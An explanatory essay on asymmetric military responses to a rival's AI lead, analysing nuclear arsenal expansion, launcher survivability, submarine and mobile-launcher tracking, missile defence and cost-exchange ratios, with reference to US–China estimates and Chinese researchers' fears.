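# Asymmetric military responses to a rival's AI advantage

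## What an asymmetric response is

An asymmetric response is a countermeasure that offsets a rival's military advantage by other means instead of matching it. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but it now applies to AI because armed forces want software that picks targets out of sensor data, coordinates people with machines, advises commanders and steers uncrewed vehicles. Suppose one nuclear-armed state (the leading state) becomes noticeably better at using such software than another, and that rival (the lagging state) believes it is behind. The lagging state has four broad choices: try to match the leader's AI, live with the gap, negotiate over it, or offset it.

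In a symmetric response, the lagging state tries to match its rival by buying more chips, training better models and putting them into its own forces. The drawback is that it has chosen to compete where its rival is strongest.

Living with the gap can be a reasonable choice. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He contends that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will give no state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or a perfect defence against one. If he is right, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can lose the AI race and still be safe from invasion.

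Negotiation has had some success. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats this agreement as a sign of shared interest in avoiding accidental war. Limits on AI itself are harder to negotiate. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, so inspectors could verify a limit only by looking deep into a state's military and economic secrets.

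The remaining option is to offset the rival's advantage. Whether a response is asymmetric depends on the advantage it answers, whatever the weapon. Building more warheads is a symmetric response to a rival's warhead buildup, but it is asymmetric when it answers the rival's lead in AI. The same missile can serve both purposes, and a government may have several motives for buying it, so the purchase alone is little proof that the government is responding to AI.

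### Procurement, doctrine and practice

A lagging state can change what it buys (procurement), what it plans and says it will do (doctrine), or how it runs its forces from day to day (practice). Kristensen and Korda (2026) describe recent examples of all three in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. They attribute none of these examples to AI, so the examples are only analogies for a response to AI.

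France's M51, the ballistic missile its submarines carry, is an example from procurement. France keeps upgrading it, and analysts think each version has a longer range and a better chance of getting through an adversary's missile defences. The newest version entered service in October 2025.

An asymmetric response can be a change in doctrine, and Russia offers an example. In November 2024 it revised its published nuclear policy and appeared to widen the range of circumstances in which it could use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda think the war in Ukraine probably explains the new wording, and add that the mixed performance of Russia's conventional weapons there could deepen its reliance on nuclear ones. That would be a simple form of offsetting, much like the American "New Look" of the 1950s, which used nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet armies. A state might one day rely on nuclear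 weapons in the same way to make up for inferior AI.

Practice covers alert levels, dispersal and covert action. According to the US Department of Defense, China's rocket force now holds drills that keep some units at heightened readiness, and it rehearses firing before an adversary's missiles can hit the launch positions. Russia spread many of its bombers over three more airbases in 2025, the year Ukrainian drones damaged several of its bombers. Sabotaging a rival's AI laboratories would also count as practice, since it requires neither a new class of weapon nor a published plan.

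A state's military practice can change while its declared doctrine stays the same. China reaffirmed in a white paper of November 2025 that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons, but its drills have meanwhile moved towards faster launch.

### Terms from nuclear strategy

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Enough weapons must survive, someone must be alive and able to order their use, and enough warheads must get past the attacker's defences. Nuclear states have long favoured missile submarines for this purpose because they are hard to find. Kristensen and Korda list several motives for nuclear modernisation, including ageing weapons and corporate lobbying, and rank the wish to keep a secure second strike as perhaps the most important.

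A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Some missiles carry several warheads that fly to separate targets, and one such missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. If two states each have ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile, the side that fires first can in theory use one missile to destroy all ten of the other's, along with their hundred warheads. This can alarm both governments even if neither wants a war.

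First-strike stability is a situation in which neither side feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says it should come only if somebody deliberately chooses it. The article argues that AI's effect on stability will depend above all on how confident states are that they could retaliate after a first strike, because more confident states are less likely to hand dangerous tasks to machines. It concedes that the evidence needed to test this theory does not yet exist.

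The last of these ideas is the security dilemma. One state's measures for its own safety make another state less safe, the other responds, and the first ends up no safer than before. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes a similar pattern in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), in which great powers protect their security and dominance in ways that deepen everyone's sense of insecurity, which leads to more of the same.

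AI policy already offers an example. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down and take care. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. A Chinese planner may well believe Amodei is sincere and still see an open-ended plan to keep China behind.

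### Where the three powers stand

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 are as follows.

| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 620 | 620 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes usable warheads in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. The US and Russian figures have been harder to check since February 2026, when New START, the last treaty requiring the two countries to exchange data, expired without a replacement. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than the estimate in the table. The Chinese figure of 34 is very uncertain and rests partly on private statements by American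 officials. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but for now the United States has about six times as many usable warheads as China.

The United States clearly leads China in AI, but the size of its lead is disputed. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of model capability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months, while the trade publication Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that tighter American controls could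 increase it to nine.

By contrast, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in China's state-run newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. A percentage gap and a lag in months are different measures, and scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for every model. Even so, 3 percent is hard to reconcile with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking. Tom's Hardware reports that the best American model scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model scored 47, although a recent change in method had slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores.

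The US leads China by far more in chips than in AI models. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

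Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with so little hardware partly through ingenuity and partly by renting computing power elsewhere in Asia. Anthropic, an interested party, also accuses them of large-scale distillation, training models on the outputs of stronger ones. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it. In 2025, Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* predicted that Chinese models would probably catch up that year while the United States kept far more computing power. According to Epoch AI's figures, the United States did keep far more computing power, but Chinese models did not catch up.

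### From models to fielded forces

These numbers come largely from tests of skills such as mathematics, reasoning and programming, and none of them measures military strength. A high score does not mean that an army can find a missile launcher in a forest. To turn a good model into a working military system, an army also needs secure hardware, military data, testing, training, and officers who are willing to rely on it.

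Senior national security figures interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. OpenAI published the paper and, because it sells AI, gains from urging armies to adopt it. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise identifies the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems as a key obstacle for the American military. Nuclear forces seem even more cautious. Kristensen and Korda report the working assumption that these forces use AI mainly to predict maintenance needs, run training simulators and monitor forces, and keep it out of targeting and launch authority.

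Seven months is also short by military standards. The first of the new American Columbia-class missile submarines is about 17 months late. A military that adopted second-best models quickly could field better AI than a rival that was slow to adopt the best ones. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack. A leader that was good at adoption, however, might turn a lead of months into one of years.

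### Why a state might offset a lead, and do so early

The obvious reason to respond asymmetrically is cost. To match American AI, China would need more chips than export controls let it buy or its own industry can make. It might need only decoys, random movement, computers with no connection to outside networks, or another way of delivering a warhead to frustrate a rival's AI, and Fearon lists all of these among a defender's options. The precedent is missile defence, which a rival can answer without building its own, as the Soviet Union did when it looked for ways past American defences. SIPRI cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

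How quickly a government can carry out an offset depends on the kind of offset. It can rewrite its doctrine by decree, as Russia did, and raise alert levels even faster. New weapons take longer. Russia's Sarmat, a heavy intercontinental missile, is more than eight years behind schedule, and far more of its test launches have failed than succeeded.

A state can also build on the weapons it already has. Russia's nuclear stockpile is larger than America's, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country. A government with missile factories and trained crews has less to learn by building more missiles than by trying to overtake the world's best AI companies.

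A government may also act before any real gap opens. Karl Mueller, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders believe it can do. Even if AI never makes a disarming strike possible, a government that expects its rival to be capable of one soon may launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that such a government may feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon's reassurance is about what AI will achieve, so it does not cover a government that acts on its fear of what AI might achieve.

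Those guesses will probably run high at first. New technologies tend to go through what *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls "hype periods", in which people credit them with more than they can do. Later, people can come to trust a technology less than it deserves. Experience will not settle guesses about a disarming strike, since nobody can rehearse one against a real opponent. Sarah Kreps concludes that the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger, because it leads developers to cut corners on safety.

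States also have reason to act early because submarines and missiles serve for decades, and planners have to guess what sensors an enemy will eventually use to find them. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before, which would bring a century's worth of progress in ten years. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's life. A state that relies on a handful of submarines cannot wait for proof of such progress, because by then it would be too late to build something else.

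Public claims in the leading state make the guessing worse. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, roughly two to three times the average that Epoch AI measured. A planner in Beijing who takes this seriously has reason to prepare for a gap of that size now. Qian describes a similar fear among some Americans, who still worry that China is catching up, or even winning, although a year of evaluations has consistently put Chinese models behind. A state can evidently believe it is behind, and arm accordingly, while it is ahead.

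## How an AI lead could threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent

A state that falls behind in AI has most to fear from a disarming strike, a counterforce strike that leaves the victim almost nothing to retaliate with. A government that believed its rival could carry one out could no longer count on its own nuclear weapons to deter an attack or help it resist blackmail.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale divides a strike on a rival's nuclear forces into five tasks: delaying the victim's decision to launch, finding its missile submarines, finding its mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding), hitting its silos accurately, and intercepting whatever survives. He sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that by then AI can do most programming and routine office work. AI could run inside the sensors and weapons,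 for instance to pick out a launcher in satellite images, and it could help engineers design and build satellites, drones and interceptors faster and more cheaply. Pimpale puts more weight on the engineering. His list of tasks is more reliable than his estimates of success, because much of the information a full calculation would need is secret and many of his cost figures are his own guesses.

Destroying a rival's nuclear forces is far easier in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations and have only a handful of submarines at sea. Once either government raises its alert level, it moves its launchers into hiding and sends more submarines to sea. A surprise attack in peacetime is therefore the easiest technically, but it requires a leader who is willing to start a nuclear war when there is no crisis.

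### Finding mobile launchers

An attacker has to watch launchers almost continuously to catch them after they leave their garrisons. Cameras fail at night and under cloud. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes received by a moving satellite into one sharp picture, works in both conditions. According to Pimpale, radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, so crews can drive between passes and hide during them. A larger constellation would close the gaps. The United States is developing one to follow moving vehicles and plans to launch the first satellites in 2028.

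A country could build such a constellation without advanced AI, but AI would help interpret the data it collects. Human analysts cannot follow every lorry in Russia or China. Software might, if it could combine radar images, photographs, intercepted signals and drone footage (sensor fusion) fast enough to keep track of a vehicle. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out this argument and then gives reasons to doubt it. Even after a launcher is found, it may move before its location can be sent to a weapon and the weapon can reach it.

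If a mobile launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour as soon as a satellite spots it, it can travel 20 kilometres in the time a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and China, which is about 30 minutes. It could then be anywhere its roads allow within a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres. A missile from a submarine near the coast might need only ten minutes, but the launcher could still travel nearly seven kilometres. The attacker would have to keep tracking the launcher and correct the weapon's course in flight, and do the same for every other launcher in a very large country. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate, although he makes an exception for a strike without any warning.

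Geography and air defence also make mobile launchers harder to find. Mountains cast radar shadows, and Pimpale notes that many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains for this reason. Drones could look into the valleys, but most are slow, dozens would have to cross defended airspace, and spotting even one would alert the defender to the attack. The defender can also put up covers and decoys within months. Pimpale still rates destroying mobile launchers as the most likely of his five tasks to succeed, partly because each launcher fires only one missile, which interceptors could then attack. He is much less confident once the defender has had time to disperse and hide the launchers.

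### Tracking submarines

During the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines without AI. It laid underwater microphones across the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, then sent attack submarines to follow the Soviet submarines that the microphones picked up. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said his staff knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were, in port or at sea. Pimpale thinks the United States has probably lost this ability as submarines have become quieter. In 2018, a retired Navy intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find even China's submarines, which are noisier than Russia's, at the start of a crisis.

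Every method of searching for a submarine runs into a physical limit, as Pimpale's survey of the main sensors makes clear.

| Sensor | What it looks for | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | The submarine's own noise | Background noise in the ocean can drown out a quiet submarine |
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull | Range of roughly 50 to 100 km, and the sound gives away the searching ship |
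| Magnetic detector | The metal hull | The signal fades with the cube of distance; a Chinese detector of 2017 could reach about 6 km |
| Radar satellite | Disturbances on the surface | Works best on fast or shallow submarines, and not under ice |
| Laser satellite | Light reflected from the hull | Reaches about 200 m down, and not through cloud or ice |

AI can pick fainter sounds out of the noise, combine weak clues from several sensors, and steer uncrewed vehicles that search for submarines or follow them. But a magnetic detector must still become eight times as sensitive to double its range, because the magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance. A detector with a range of six kilometres covers about 113 square kilometres. An attacker would need more than 3,000 of them to cover even a small sea like the Yellow Sea.

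Horowitz also thinks that finding even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that their owner would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. Underwater vehicles must be quiet enough to escape notice and carry enough power to stay out for long periods, but their small size limits their batteries and sensors. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a vehicle that has found a submarine may struggle to report it in time.

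Specialists disagree about whether new technology will help submarines or their hunters more. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better acoustic sensors, large-scale data analysis and underwater drones favour the hunters, with AI only one of several causes. Pimpale reports that they did not examine the technologies in depth, but that Stefanick did in a 2025 study and concluded that submarines had more to gain over the next 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but argues that a large AI lead would give one side many years of progress before the other. By his estimate, a leader could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years, whereas a new submarine would take five to seven years even with AI doing most of the design.

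Russia and China keep their missile submarines in coastal waters that their navies can defend, so the United States would know roughly where to look for them but would have to search under attack. American missile submarines are scattered across the Atlantic and Pacific, so China would have to search both oceans.

### Destroying silos before their missiles leave

Missile silos are easy to find but hard to destroy. Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target in which half the warheads land. Blast weakens so quickly with distance that halving this radius cuts the explosive power needed to destroy a silo to about an eighth. Lieber and Press noted in 2017 that many countries already had short- and medium-range missiles with a circular error probable of 50 metres, though no intercontinental missile was that accurate. At that accuracy,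 a five-kiloton warhead, a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could destroy a hardened silo. At 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough.

Smaller warheads matter mainly because they would kill fewer people. In a 1986 simulation that Pimpale cites, an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads killed 100,000 to 200,000 people by blast and 2.2 million to 14.9 million by fallout. He thinks a strike with very small, very accurate warheads might kill only tens of thousands, and that some leaders would find this easier to contemplate. He expects AI to help improve guidance because it depends heavily on software. But silos are only some of the targets, and in the same simulation, attacks on bomber bases, which are closer to cities, killed 4.2 million to 6.7 million people by blast.

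The number of targets is another obstacle. In a 2006 study, Lieber and Press counted 799 points that the United States would have to hit to destroy Russia's fixed nuclear targets at low alert, and calculated that this would take 2,890 warheads, far more than it deploys today. Greater accuracy would reduce the number of warheads needed, but China is adding targets. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* reports that China is building new missile submarines and has returned bombers to a nuclear role. Liang (2026) reports an American intelligence finding that China has put missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. An attacker that cannot tell which silos are full would have to hit all of them.

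Striking a rival's silos does not destroy its missiles if they have already been launched. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The sensors must detect the attack and warn the leadership, leaders must interpret the warning and send an order, crews must carry it out, and the missiles must fly clear of the blasts. Pimpale points out that these steps happen in sequence, so the attacker gains time by delaying any one of them. A submarine close to the coast could hit targets 3,000 kilometres inland within ten minutes, and in their 2006 study Lieber and Press expected Russia's leaders to need at least 15 minutes to understand the situation and respond.

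This tactic relies on existing missiles, and Pimpale considers it the least dependent on AI of all his tasks. AI would contribute mostly through cyber operations, by finding flaws in the old software that runs nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use). Many of these computers have no internet connection, though the Stuxnet virus reached computers that were isolated in the same way. An attacker can also hardly test its cyber weapon on the real system, because a defender who noticed the test could fix the flaw and raise the alert. Many spare buried cables to the silos would also make communications hard to cut. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese analysts proposed similar remedies in 2021, including more backup networks and infrastructure that outsiders would find harder to map.

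The attacker also has to keep its preparations secret. Moving submarines, bombers and missile crews into place would take months and involve several branches of its armed forces, and a single leak could prompt the rival to hide its launchers and submarines. AI might help with the planning, but it could not guarantee that nobody leaks the plan or notices submarines gathering near the coast.

### Intercepting what survives

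An attacker would need missile defence to stop any weapons its first strike missed. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of destroying its target. If it fired four at every warhead, and their failures were independent, its chance of stopping any one warhead would be 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 percent. It would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads, and its chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent. By Pimpale's count, a missile submarine carries ten to 20 missiles with up to eight warheads on each, so today's defences could not cope with even one submarine that survived the attack.

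The planned Golden Dome shield is supposed to do better than existing defenses, partly by putting interceptors in orbit. These would hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it could release its warheads and decoys. The idea dates from Brilliant Pebbles, a 1987 American plan for 10,000 orbiting interceptors. The main weakness of orbiting interceptors is that they circle the Earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. If it takes 10,000 interceptors to be sure of having one in the right place, it takes 100,000 to stop ten missiles fired together from the same spot. A submarine can fire about one missile a minute, which leaves little time to sink it after the first launch.

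Pimpale thinks AI could bring the cost of 100,000 interceptors down to about $20 billion, half for launches and half for the interceptors. That is very optimistic, since he assumes that launch prices fall from $1,600 to $100 per kilogram and that each one-tonne interceptor costs about $100,000. At today's launch price and the $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor that the old Brilliant Pebbles figures imply, the same constellation would cost $250 billion to $310 billion. Pimpale himself doubts that AI can speed up mass production as much as it speeds up design, because much of what factory workers know has never been written down.

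A rival has reason to worry about such a shield well before it could stop a full attack. Pimpale considers a defence against an intact arsenal implausible. But a shield that 600 warheads would overwhelm might well stop the 20 or 30 that survived a first strike. A Chinese planner could therefore see Golden Dome as a way to block retaliation after an American first strike, even if the Americans building it see it as purely defensive.

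Fears that a rival's technology could weaken a nuclear deterrent predate AI. In 1967 the United States announced Sentinel, a thin missile shield with 672 planned interceptors, intended largely to counter China's small arsenal. China later protested strongly when the United States deployed THAAD, a regional missile defence system, in South Korea. The system's obvious purpose was to protect South Korea from North Korea, but China feared that it might also help the United States tell Chinese warheads from decoys. These cases are only analogies, since AI caused neither. Golden Dome did not arise from AI either, but cheap AI-assisted manufacturing could make it more dangerous to retaliatory forces.

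### How perfect the strike must be

Success at one task can make up for partial failure at another. A good shield allows the attacker to miss a submarine, and jammed communications might delay the submarine's orders until somebody finds it. Pimpale relies heavily on such combinations, but they still leave little room for error. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs article by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, argues that the attacker would need near-perfect success and that its rivals would adapt. Destroying 95 percent of China's roughly 620 warheads would still leave about 31, enough to destroy several cities.

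A defender can often hide a launcher for less than it costs an attacker to find it. AI can also help the side that hides, and Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* includes Edward Geist's view that it may do more for deception than for surveillance. Pimpale replies that a state with much better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. He estimates that such a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm its rival, which would give the rival some time to adapt.

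That is a long time compared with the American lead over China. A state only seven months behind would have equally good AI well before the leader had finished building its satellites and interceptors, and could use it to develop countermeasures. Pimpale concedes that a small lead makes the scheme harder, but expects that AI that helps to develop better AI could widen the gap. According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that a rival could be vulnerable for a time if it adapted too slowly. Horowitz similarly says the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and strike weapons all improved faster than most experts expect. The length of any such period of vulnerability would depend at least as much on manufacturing and launch capacity as on AI models.

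### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers, along with interviews with experts and former American officials. According to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the review, military researchers fear that American AI will make China's nuclear missiles easier to find and destroy. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that China must ask whether, in an extreme case, the United States could combine AI-assisted reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said China worries that AI could let the United States strike as soon as a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, which Horowitz doubts anyone can do.

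Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to cut its nuclear decision-making process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* describes this as the researchers' own scenario. The figure refers to how quickly Americans might decide, not how long China would have to respond, and it isn't a measurement of anything the United States has built. US Strategic Command has said that it wants AI to improve its decision-making, but that is a much more modest goal than deciding in 90 seconds.

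Even if the researchers are right, cutting the decision time from 15 minutes to 90 seconds would shorten only one of the delays that protect a mobile launcher. The missile would still need 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the launcher could keep driving. The change would matter more to leaders in Beijing, who might have less time to respond in a crisis, as Actualno's *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети* explains.

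The review is good evidence that Chinese researchers have these fears, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government believes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. Fiona Cunningham, who studies Chinese military writing, explains in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that open publications can reveal what the armed forces research and teach, but not their war plans or what leaders were thinking when they made a decision. China officially says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires.

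AI does not explain why China's nuclear buildup began, because Xi Jinping started it about ten years ago, before the current AI boom. He wanted enough missiles to survive a first strike. The 320 or so new silos and the July 2026 test of a submarine-launched missile serve the same purpose. AI may well have become one of several reasons to continue the buildup, but the review does not show that it caused any particular purchase.

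Chinese planners still cannot dismiss the danger just because nobody has proved it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* explains that the size of a retaliatory force depends on a judgement about an enemy's capabilities and intentions. Washington keeps secret how well it can track submarines today, and it would have good reason to hide a breakthrough because publicity would prompt countermeasures. Pimpale suggests that a state could secretly adapt commercial internet satellites to search for submarines. A Chinese planner who sees no sign of such a system therefore learns little about whether it exists.

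China would waste money on unneeded missiles if it overestimated American AI, but if it underestimated American AI, it could lose its ability to retaliate and find out only during an attack. A cautious planner will therefore prepare for a capability that the United States may never have. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, this fear could also make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

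## Building a larger nuclear arsenal

The simplest response a lagging state can buy is more of the weapons it already has, in the hope that enough of them will survive a first strike and reach their targets. A short formula gives the number it needs:

warheads arriving = warheads deployed × chance each survives × chance each gets past defences

A hypothetical state has 100 warheads. If a rival attacked, one in five would survive, and half of those would get past the rival's defences, so ten would reach their targets. If the rival's AI became better at finding launchers, only one in twenty would survive the attack.

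| Case | Warheads deployed | Survive | Get past defences | Arrive on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's AI improves | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| After it improves | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| After the state expands its arsenal | 400 | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The state has to build 300 more warheads just to get back to where it started. If the rival also built a shield that halved the share getting through, the state would need 800 in all. But raising the survival rate from 5 to 10 percent, for instance with decoys, would help as much as doubling the arsenal, and may well be cheaper.

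A state that wants to be able to retaliate does not need to match its rival warhead for warhead. The size of the rival's arsenal matters to that state only because it affects how many of its own warheads would survive an attack.

### When every launcher has the same weakness

An average does not show the risk that all the launchers fail together. Suppose the state puts all 400 warheads on lorries and the rival learns to track lorries. Almost none would survive, even if the state had built 800. If the chance of such a breakthrough is one in four, adding lorries will not reduce it.

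A mixture of launchers reduces the risk that the whole force becomes vulnerable at once. If the state divides its warheads evenly among lorries, silos and submarines, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of becoming vulnerable, the chance that all three do is one in 64. A breakthrough against one type of launcher would still leave the state two-thirds of its force to rely on. China displayed land-based, sea-based and air-launched nuclear weapons together for the first time at a parade in September 2025.

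These chances are not fully independent, however. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the radar satellites an attacker would use to look for submarine wakes could also look for mobile launchers. One satellite programme might therefore make both more vulnerable. Different launchers may also depend on the same leaders and communications for their orders.

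A new kind of launcher also has to be able to survive an attack. In *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces* (2011), the Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang judged China's Type 094 missile submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow waters. He also expected missiles fired from China's coastal waters to face three layers of American defences. China has since fitted these submarines with longer-range missiles, which let them stay closer to home but don't make them quieter. It is also building more of them alongside a new class, the Type 096.

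### Wu's model of China's arsenal

Wu later published a fuller version of this kind of calculation. *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) uses a simplified nuclear exchange model to work out what a country would have left to fire after an enemy struck first. Wu applied it to hypothetical attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010.

China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in all three cases. It was especially weak in 2000, before China had mobile, solid-fuel intercontinental missiles. By 2010 China had some, but it still could not be confident of landing even one warhead on the United States.

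Wu concludes that China's leaders set a very low standard for deterrence. They thought an enemy would hold back if it could not be sure of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. In a summary of a talk on the model, Wu (2019) adds that the leaders relied on the taboo against using nuclear weapons and cared more about keeping political control of their own weapons than about making sure the weapons would survive an attack.

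How much deterrence the imaginary state above loses depends heavily on its government's standard. After the rival's AI improves, each of the state's 100 warheads has a 2.5 percent chance of arriving. If their fates are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. The state has lost little if its government considers one destroyed city a sufficient deterrent, but it has lost most of its deterrent if the government wants ten warheads to arrive.

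Not everyone accepts that China was content with so little. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) describe China's strategy as one of assured retaliation and warn that American advances could push it to expand its forces to keep that strategy working. On their account, the old arsenal fell short of what China wanted. But if Wu is right, China lived for decades with a degree of vulnerability that it no longer accepts, so something other than vulnerability must explain the change.

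Wu also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent back below its 2010 level, given China's wealth and technical skill. He wrote before the current AI race, but also before China built most of its new silos. His three cases end in 2010, so his model cannot be used to judge how China's current force would fare against AI-assisted surveillance.

### Who can afford the competition

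A larger arsenal works only if the lagging state can afford to keep adding to it. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. Pimpale illustrates it with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The state building interceptors must spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on missiles, so it will probably give up first.

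He argues that AI could reverse this. If the leading state automated most of the design, integration and production work, its interceptors might cost $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. The leading state would then spend ten cents to counter each dollar its rival spent on missiles, and every missile the rival added would leave the rival further behind.

The example's $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold cut from $10 million. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

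His evidence does not support a hundredfold cut either. He looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spent 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went on producing and launching what they sold. Even if AI made research, administration and sales free, about a third to a half of the costs would remain. For a hundredfold cut, the companies would also have to reduce production and launch costs by about 97 or 98 percent.

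Pimpale replies that production also includes much desk work, and that the price of parts includes the suppliers' own engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This is a fair point, but he attributes the high price partly to small production runs, which leave each buyer paying a large share of the design and testing costs. An order for tens of thousands would lower the price with or without AI, and a lagging state that built missiles in large numbers would benefit in the same way.

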